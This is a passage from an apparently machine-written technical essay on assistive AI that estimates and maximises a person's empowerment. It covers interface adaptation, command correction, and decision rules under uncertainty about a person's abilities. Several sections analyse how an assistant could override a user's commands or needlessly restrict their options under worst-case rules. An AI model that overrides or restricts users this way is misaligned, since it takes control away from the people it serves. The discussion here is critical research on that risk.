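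The benefit varied between people. In *Automatically generating user interfaces adapted to users' motor and vision capabilities*, Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld describe a preliminary study of a related version, SUPPLE++. One participant could complete tasks that she couldn't perform with a standard interface. The others saved 20% of their time on average, but individual results ranged from a 3% slowdown to a 43% speedup. The average leaves out the participant who gained most, because there is no baseline time for a task she couldn't complete.

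SUPPLE optimises speed, so it doesn't estimate empowerment. Its task is also easier because it changes how people reach a program's functions without determining which functions they should have. An empowerment-maximising assistant could use the same measurements to decide that a function isn't worth offering, and a measurement error would then make the person lose the function as well as some time.

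### Commands the person didn't intend

The program can also correct the commands a person sends without changing the interface. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, tested this with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that people with severe motor impairments can use to drive a wheelchair or robot. It recognises four signals: a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. In their experiment, two of the signals moved a simulated robot and the other two switched which direction it could move in.

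Two tests measured each user's choice errors and execution noise separately. In the first, the screen showed an action, such as moving forwards, and the user selected the signal for it. This measured choice errors, such as confusing the signals. In the second, the screen named a signal, such as "soft puff", and the user produced it. This measured execution noise in the user's breath.

The program combined the results using Bayes' rule:

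p(action | measured signal) ∝ p(action) × Σ p(measured signal | intended signal) × p(intended signal | action)

The sum runs over the four signals that the person might have intended. If the most likely action differed from the command received and the program's confidence was high enough, the program blocked the command in one condition and replaced it with the inferred command in another.

Ten people each did 36 short trials. Replacing commands significantly shortened completion times and raised the share of trials completed, and it reduced the reported workload. Blocking commands made trials slower than giving no help, because people had to stop and work out what the program would accept. Participants still felt that they finished more efficiently with blocking than with no help.

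The researchers had set the route in advance, so the program could predict fairly well what each person should do next. Its ability to correct commands depends largely on such predictions. Suppose there are only two signals, and each comes out as the other 10% of the time. If the program assigns a 99% probability to the person intending the first signal and then receives the second, there is still a 92% chance that the person intended the first. If it considers both equally likely beforehand, that chance is only 10%, and it should leave the command unchanged.

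Correction therefore helps people who follow the expected route but takes control away from people who want to leave it. With the 99% expectation, the program could replace every unexpected signal with the expected one. The person would then get the intended result 99% of the time instead of 90%. But both signals would have the same effect, so the choice between them would carry 0 bits, down from 0.53. An assistant that maximises empowerment and has no expectations about goals would account for this loss, but it would have little basis for correcting anyone.

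London and Heidari give four conditions for overriding a competent adult. Whoever intervenes must know what the person would choose after proper consideration, the person must be unaware of some relevant fact, there must be no way to tell them, and the burden must be proportionate. Stopping a wheelchair that is about to roll into traffic may meet all four. If there is time to ask the user "Did you mean to turn?", the third condition isn't met, because the user can be told about the danger.

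Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether any of their ten participants had a motor impairment. The same gap is common in the evidence on empowerment, most of which comes from simulated people, game players and programmers. Simulated impairments can be useful in accessibility research. A project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, proposes a "Mouse Perturber" that adds noise to an unimpaired person's movements for early tests of a design, which can expose buttons that are too small before a disabled participant has to struggle with them. But added noise doesn't reproduce fatigue, pain, or the techniques someone develops over years of living with a tremor, so the simulated user may be more or less capable than the real one.

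### The same person at different times

Measuring one person can also produce a misleading average, because that person's ability varies over time. Gopinath and colleagues say that fatigue, stress and saliva collecting in the straw can cause unintended signals. Wobbrock and colleagues place limitations on a scale from seconds to decades, with the noise of a passing lorry near the short end and a spinal cord injury near the long end.

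Suppose someone always takes 3 seconds per press. While their medication is working, they slip as rarely as the accurate group, and when it wears off, they slip as often as the other group. If the assistant averages their slip rates over the day, it installs 64 buttons. This works well until the medication wears off, when each item takes 22.5 seconds instead of the 12.2 it would take with four large buttons.

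Switching layouts during the day would solve this if the assistant could detect the change. Wobbrock and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. They found that walking increased task time by 18% with fixed phone interfaces, but not with one that enlarged its text and buttons whenever the user started to walk. Walking is easy for a phone to detect, but a rise in slips is harder to interpret, because it could mean that medication is wearing off or that the person is talking to someone. A panel that keeps changing its layout also makes people search for buttons whose positions they had learned.

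Progressive illness makes the error grow more slowly, and in one direction. If a person's slip rate rises by one percentage point a month, an assistant that relies on a single test at the start will underestimate the rate by 12 points after a year. One that averages the past 12 months will underestimate it by about 6 points. A one-month average almost removes the delay but includes fewer presses, so a bad week with a cold could look like a decline, though the person may know which it was.

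### Measuring, grouping or asking

Measuring ability takes effort from the person being tested, and people with the least stamina may find it hardest. Gopinath and colleagues had participants repeat the training and the first test until they reached a minimum level of proficiency. Wobbrock and colleagues would prefer to measure ability from everyday use, without separate tests, but everyday use doesn't show which button the person meant to press. Researchers are also still working out what to measure. Mitchell and Wobbrock (2024), in *Characterizing "Motor Ability" for Ability-Based Design*, set out to define motor ability, a term that ability-based design depends on.

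A group model can shorten the process. If the assistant knows that everyone belongs to one of the two equally large groups, it can be 96% certain that a person is in the accurate group after 20 presses without a slip on the eight-button panel. If it didn't know about the groups, it could conclude as little from those 20 presses as from 20 climbs without a fall.

That shortcut fails for people who fit neither group. An assistant that sorted people by speed would give 64 buttons to someone who is slow and also slips often, and they would need 22.5 seconds per item. Familiar labels can mislead too. *Input Accessibility*, an analysis of how age and motor ability relate to performance with input devices, found that some of the 32 fastest participants had motor impairments and five of the 32 slowest reported none. A label may be a reasonable guide for the first few presses, but it shouldn't outweigh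 what the assistant then observes.

Letting people set their own parameters avoids much of the measurement. Someone can try all three panels and keep the one they like. Ten requests on each would take about three minutes for someone in the slow group and five for someone in the fast group. For the fast group, ten requests are too few to separate four buttons from eight reliably, because a couple of unlucky slips can outweigh the difference. People also have to know that the setting exists and be able to use the menu that contains it.

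The two methods can work together. SUPPLE generates a first version of the interface from measurements, and *Automatically generating personalized user interfaces with Supple* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2010) describes how users can then adapt it during use. Wobbrock and colleagues recommend that people be able to inspect, override and reverse automatic changes. A system that estimates empowerment should therefore treat a person's correction as evidence about its model, and follow the correction even before the model is updated.

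Settings can also reveal less than measurements. A request for large buttons gives a rough hint about someone's hands, but a record of every slip, with the time of day, could show when their medication wears off or how fast an illness is progressing, which an employer or insurer might want to know. The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure, a project to carry people's accessibility settings from one device to another, lets people store them online or on a token they keep. An assistant could similarly keep the raw measurements on the person's device and share only the chosen layout.

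Some objections would remain even if the measurements were accurate and private. The disability-rights activist Frank Bowe, whom Wobbrock and colleagues quote, looked forward in 1987 to a time when people would pay attention to disabled workers' skills and interests instead of what those workers couldn't do. An assistant that begins by testing for deficits, or presumes them from a diagnosis, still focuses on what people can't do. Special equipment can also carry a stigma. Wobbrock and colleagues note that some people would rather not be seen using it, and cite research in which at most 60% of those who said they needed access technology used it. Someone may therefore keep the same 64-button panel as everyone else in the office, even if they know that four large buttons would be faster.

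## Estimating empowerment without committing to one model of the person

Tests, settings and questions help an assistant estimate what a person can do, but it often has to act while several capability models still fit the evidence. Some will keep fitting however long it watches, because behaviour alone can't separate inability from preference. The assistant can keep all the models that fit, or assign each one a probability, and look for an action that works tolerably well under all of them.

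No published study appears to have estimated human empowerment without committing to one model of the person. Recent systems, such as the coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained, rely on one model at a time. The evidence therefore comes from related fields and from examples small enough to check by hand.

### Two types of person and one menu

Suppose an assistant has to choose a menu length for someone whose β it considers equally likely to be 1 or 3. Heitzig and Potham's menu formula gives the person's power in each case, but they don't apply it to an uncertain β, so this example and its figures are not theirs. With z = 2, the best menu has two options if β is 1 and 19 if β is 3.

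Write P(k, β) for the power that a menu of k options gives. The assistant could choose k by any of these rules:

- Averaging takes the menu with the highest average power, Σ w(β) P(k, β), where w(β) is the probability of each β.
- Worst-case choice takes the menu whose lowest power is highest, or max over k of min over β of P(k, β).
- Minimax regret starts from regret, the power a person loses compared with the best menu for them. It takes the menu whose largest regret is smallest.

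| Options | Power if β = 1 | Power if β = 3 | Average | Largest regret | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.54 | Worst-case choice |
| 6 | −0.43 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 0.52 | Averaging and minimax regret |
| 19 | −1.61 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 1.71 | None |

Averaging and minimax regret agree here because the two types are equally likely. Averaging would offer 16 options if β = 3 had a probability of 90%, and two if β = 1 did. Minimax regret would offer six in both cases because it doesn't use probabilities. That helps when the assistant has no good basis for assigning probabilities, but it also lets a far-fetched model affect the menu as much as a likely one. Adding β = 5 to the set raises the minimax-regret menu to 16 options, which leaves the person with β = 1 at −1.41 bits.

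Averaging can also go wrong if the assistant first averages the types' chances of picking the right option and then calculates power from the result, instead of averaging each type's power as above. With this method, the assistant offers 12 options, and the person with β = 1 ends up with −1.09 bits. The method treats the two types as one person who is sometimes careful and sometimes careless, which hides that most of the failures fall on one type. A robot that blends several types into a single behaviour model uses this method even if nobody intended it.

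### Why worst-case choice restricts people

On any menu with at least two options, a person with a higher β picks the right one more often and so has more power. The person with the lowest β in the set therefore always has the least power. Worst-case choice produces the restrictive error by design, because it gives everyone the menu that suits that person. Adding higher values of β to the set changes nothing. But if the set includes β = 0.5, however unlikely that value is, the assistant offers a single option, and a person with β = 3 has 0 bits instead of 2.40.

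The worst-case rule makes more sense when mistakes are permanent and precautions do little harm. In the example where a robot can ask for confirmation, suppose the person's slip rate is either 1% or 10%. Under the rule, the robot asks for confirmation once. This lowers discounted success by only 0.0005 if the slip rate is 1% and raises it by 0.073 if the rate is 10%.

But worst-case choice isn't always cautious. If the set also includes a person who slips 49% of the time, that person has the lowest chance of success whatever the robot does, and confirmations only slow them down. The robot therefore stops asking for confirmation, and the person who slips 10% of the time gets the wrong result 10% of the time. Minimax regret keeps the confirmation, because the person who slips 10% of the time loses 0.073 without it, while the person who slips 49% of the time loses only 0.005 with it.

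### Planning many steps ahead

Engineers have a well-developed theory of worst-case planning. A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie somewhere in an uncertainty set U, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case:

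max over policies of min over U of the expected total reward

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces active research on the problem to the mid-2000s and relates it to a two-player game. An assistant could use the same method because the person's behaviour helps determine the next state it faces. Its reward would also be uncertain, since it calculates the person's power from a model of the person. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers this case by letting the rewards vary along with the probabilities.

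That paper also assumes that the set is convex and "rectangular", because planners can then find the best robust policy in reasonable time. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the strictest kind of rectangular set allows a separate choice of probabilities for every combination of state and action.

People's abilities don't vary as independently as a rectangular set allows. Suppose a stroke has weakened one of a person's hands, and the assistant doesn't know which. A door has a lever for each hand, and either lever opens it. The strong hand works its lever 90% of the time and the weak hand 30%, so someone who tries both opens the door 93% of the time. A rectangular set lets each lever have its own worst case, so the calculation treats both hands as weak and gives 51%. The assistant may then take over the door to help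 someone with two weak hands, a possibility that wasn't in the original set.

The shape of the set therefore matters as well as its size. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two shapes with the same total uncertainty budget and finds that one gives a less pessimistic worst-case estimate.

Minimax regret can also be applied to plans with many steps. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) presents it as a way to avoid overly conservative plans. The paper's algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent. For coupled uncertainties, an extension trades plan quality against computing time. An unknown β is a coupled uncertainty because the same person makes every choice, so an assistant would usually face the harder, coupled problem.

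### Optimising less hard

Heitzig and Potham limit the damage from a wrong model in another way. Their robot picks each action with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r × calculated long-term power)

where β_r sets how hard the robot optimises. They describe the choice of β_r as a balance between two risks. If it is too low, the robot takes actions that its own measure rates as disempowering. If it is too high, the robot takes actions that only seem empowering, because of an error in the model or because the measure leaves out some aspect of power.

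The table shows the average actual power of a person with β = 2 whose robot can offer 2, 6, 19 or 54 options. The formula's other weights are set to 1.

| β_r | Robot's model is correct | Robot assumes β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.09 | −0.31 |

A low β_r protects the person against errors in the robot's model of them. It leaves them with 0.41 bits less empowerment when the model is right, but 0.62 bits more when the model wrongly assumes β = 4. The robot cannot identify which of its scores are inflated, so it spreads its choices instead of avoiding only the inflated options. With the wrong model, choosing at random does better than any amount of optimisation.

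A more selective approach is to penalise uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham's objective does this with a parameter ρ, which lowers the score of actions with unpredictable results. The penalty applies to chance events within one model, not to disagreement between models, but a designer could treat the unknown β as another chance event. In the example where β is 1 or 3, with the other weights set to 1, the robot then offers three options at ρ = 1 and two at ρ = 3. If the penalty is strong enough, the robot chooses according to the worst case.

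A designer could also subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models, but this can restrict the person more than worst-case choice does. Suppose the assistant maximizes average power minus the full gap between the two types. With only one option, both types have 0 bits, so the models agree perfectly and there is no penalty. The assistant therefore prefers to leave the person with a single option.

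Another possibility is to forbid changes that any model in the set rates as harmful. Heitzig and Potham mention a single-model version of this, a constraint that long-term power must not fall. With β = 1 and β = 3 in the set, an assistant that inherits a menu of 54 options may cut it to 19, and one that inherits a single option may add a second. It must leave any menu of two to 19 options unchanged, because lengthening it would hurt a person with β = 1 and shortening it would hurt a person with β = 3. If one of the two models describes the person, the rule prevents the assistant from making things worse for them, but it also keeps whatever menu in that range was there first.

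### When a test is worth the trouble

All these rules treat the uncertainty as fixed, but the assistant could often reduce it by asking or testing the person. A test is useful only if at least one of its possible results would change what the assistant does. For example, the best menu has two options for every β between about 0.88 and 1.24, so finding out whether someone's β is 0.9 or 1.2 wouldn't help the assistant.

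In the two-type example, the average power is 0.76 bits with six options. An assistant that knew the true β would offer either two options or 19 and achieve an average of 1.25 bits. Knowing β therefore adds 0.49 bits per menu, which is the most any test can add.

The assistant could run an imperfect test by showing the person six options and asking them to pick a particular one. Someone with β = 1 succeeds 35% of the time, and someone with β = 3 succeeds 80% of the time. If the person succeeds, the probability that β = 3 rises from 50% to 69%, and the menu that is best on average has ten options. If they fail, the probability falls from 50% to 24%, and the best menu has three.

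| What the assistant finds out | Average power (bits) | Gain per menu (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0 |
| Result of one trial | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Person's own answer, if it is right 80% of the time | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Results of five trials | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| The true β | 1.25 | 0.49 |

Whether a trial is worth the bother depends on how often the person will use the menu. If one trial is as unwelcome as losing 1 bit once, its benefit makes up for that after nine menus. Asking people which type they are is more useful here than a single trial, as long as most of them know. A trial can be useless when the assistant is already fairly sure of the person's type. If the assistant gives β = 1 a probability of 99%, one success raises the probability of β = 3 only to about 2%, so the assistant offers two options whether the trial succeeds or fails.

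An assistant that follows worst-case choice starts with a restrictive menu and has no reason to test whether the person could use a longer one. Both types sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so no result rules out either type. Even a perfect test wouldn't improve the guarantee, because the person might turn out to have β = 1.

Reversible trials combine testing with ordinary use. The assistant can offer the six-option menu it would have chosen anyway, ask after each of the first five uses whether the person got what they wanted, and then adjust the menu's length. The person only has to give five short answers. The trial menu needs at least two options, because everyone succeeds with a single option and the assistant would learn nothing about β. If the assistant can't change the menu later, for instance because it is ordering a panel with fixed buttons, it has to test before ordering.

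### Experiments with wrong models of people

The closest experiments involve assistants that pursue a known goal but plan with a wrong model of the person. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that take effort now and bring their benefit much later, such as physiotherapy for an injured shoulder. Its AI represents progress as a chain of steps from the start to recovery. At each step the person either exercises or doesn't, and may quit. The AI can make the person temporarily more far-sighted, make the exercise feel less burdensome, or do nothing.

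Nofshin and colleagues count two models of a person as equivalent if they lead to the same best policy for the AI, even when they predict different behaviour. They prove that in their chain model the best policy always has the same pattern. The AI does nothing while the person is too far from the goal for help to work or be worthwhile, then intervenes, and then stops once the person will carry on alone. The chain model can replace any more complicated model that leads to this pattern, with no loss. This suggests that an assistant can keep its set of capability models small by merging those for which the same help is best.

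Nofshin and colleagues then simulated people who broke the chain model's assumptions and compared their AI with five simpler methods, including always giving the same kind of help. The table shows the AI's average reward in its sixth attempt with each person. Higher (less negative) is better.

| How the person differs from the model | Small mismatch: chain model | Small mismatch: best alternative | Large mismatch: chain model | Large mismatch: best alternative |
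|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sightedness fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Person doesn't always choose the best action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden of exercising fluctuates | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Model misjudges the distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

In most of the 12 tests with a small mismatch, the simple model still did best. It did badly when its estimate of the person's distance from the goal was even slightly wrong. That error is in the model's structure, so no choice of parameters can remove it. When the burden fluctuated a lot, every method performed poorly, including one that was given the person's true parameters.

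Nofshin and colleagues used only simulated people. They tested each mismatch separately, so the experiment doesn't show how several would combine. They reported results only for those who could reach the goal with ideal help. An assistant estimating what someone can do would also have to deal with people who couldn't reach it even with that help.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error about what the person wants. For any data set and any assumed model in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goals the robot gets badly wrong. In the proof, this person departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider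 unlikely.

Their second theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behaviour model

The behaviour model's error is the divergence between the person's real choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound requires the probability of each action to depend on the person's goals in a smooth, single-peaked way, and c measures how sharp the peak is. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this condition fails.

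They found the expected pattern in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, with simulated people who were short-sighted, still learning, or wrong about how the world responds. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of where the players wanted to land steadily improved. But the imitation pooled all ten people, so the result applies to a model approaching the group's average behaviour, not any one player's.

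In the menu example, the loss also grows smoothly with the error in the assumed β, unlike in the confirmation example. For a person with β = 3, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of about 0.003 bits, and an error of 1 causes a loss of 0.37 bits.

Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't carry over directly to empowerment. They measured error in the inferred reward rather than the robot's resulting performance, because in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in performance. An assistant that rearranges someone's surroundings to maximise an estimate of their empowerment may end up creating such environments. The theorem also averages over situations the person already gets into, while this assistant creates new ones.

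### When the real person isn't in the set

Each rule's guarantee applies only to the people in its set. Worst-case choice guarantees at least 0.10 bits if β is 1 or 3, but nothing for someone who always confuses the two options on its menu.

More evidence doesn't necessarily fix this, because the probabilities of the models in the set always add up to 1. The person in the earlier example reads only the first six options and chooses among those with β = 2. On a menu of 19, with every option equally likely to be the target, they succeed 19% of the time. The model with β = 1 predicts 13% and the one with β = 3 predicts 53%. After 20 trials on this menu, an assistant will typically be about 99% sure that β is 1. It then cuts the menu to two options, and the person loses 0.46 bits.

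The assistant is confident because it has only compared two wrong models. To notice the problem, it has to compare its predictions with what the person does, preferably in more than one kind of situation. This person succeeds 60% of the time with six options, which fits β = 2, but β = 2 predicts 29% with 19 options, and no single β fits the person's results on both menus. Twenty trials on one menu would rarely reveal this, so varying the menu's length is more useful than repeating the same test.

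A wider set of models is more likely to include one that fits the real person, but it also makes worst-case choice more restrictive and lets extreme models dominate minimax regret. Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over policies covers many habits that a distribution over β leaves out, and averaging can give the stranger habits little weight. Their distribution still assumes that policies with a higher reward are more likely.

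The assistant can also keep a check that doesn't depend on any capability model. For monitoring a deployed system, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a lower limit on goal revelation that needs just two figures from its logs. One is how often people get what they are trying to get (a), and the other is how often they would get it by chance (b). The limit is the divergence between the two rates:

a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

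With six equally likely goals, b is 1/6. A person who succeeds 80% of the time scores 1.40 bits, and one who succeeds 35% of the time scores 0.14. The score can't be calculated for a menu that nobody has used yet, so it can't replace a capability model in planning. But if the score drops after a change, the assistant has a reason to undo the change, even if every model in its set predicted an improvement. Someone has to record whether people got what they wanted, which usually means asking them.
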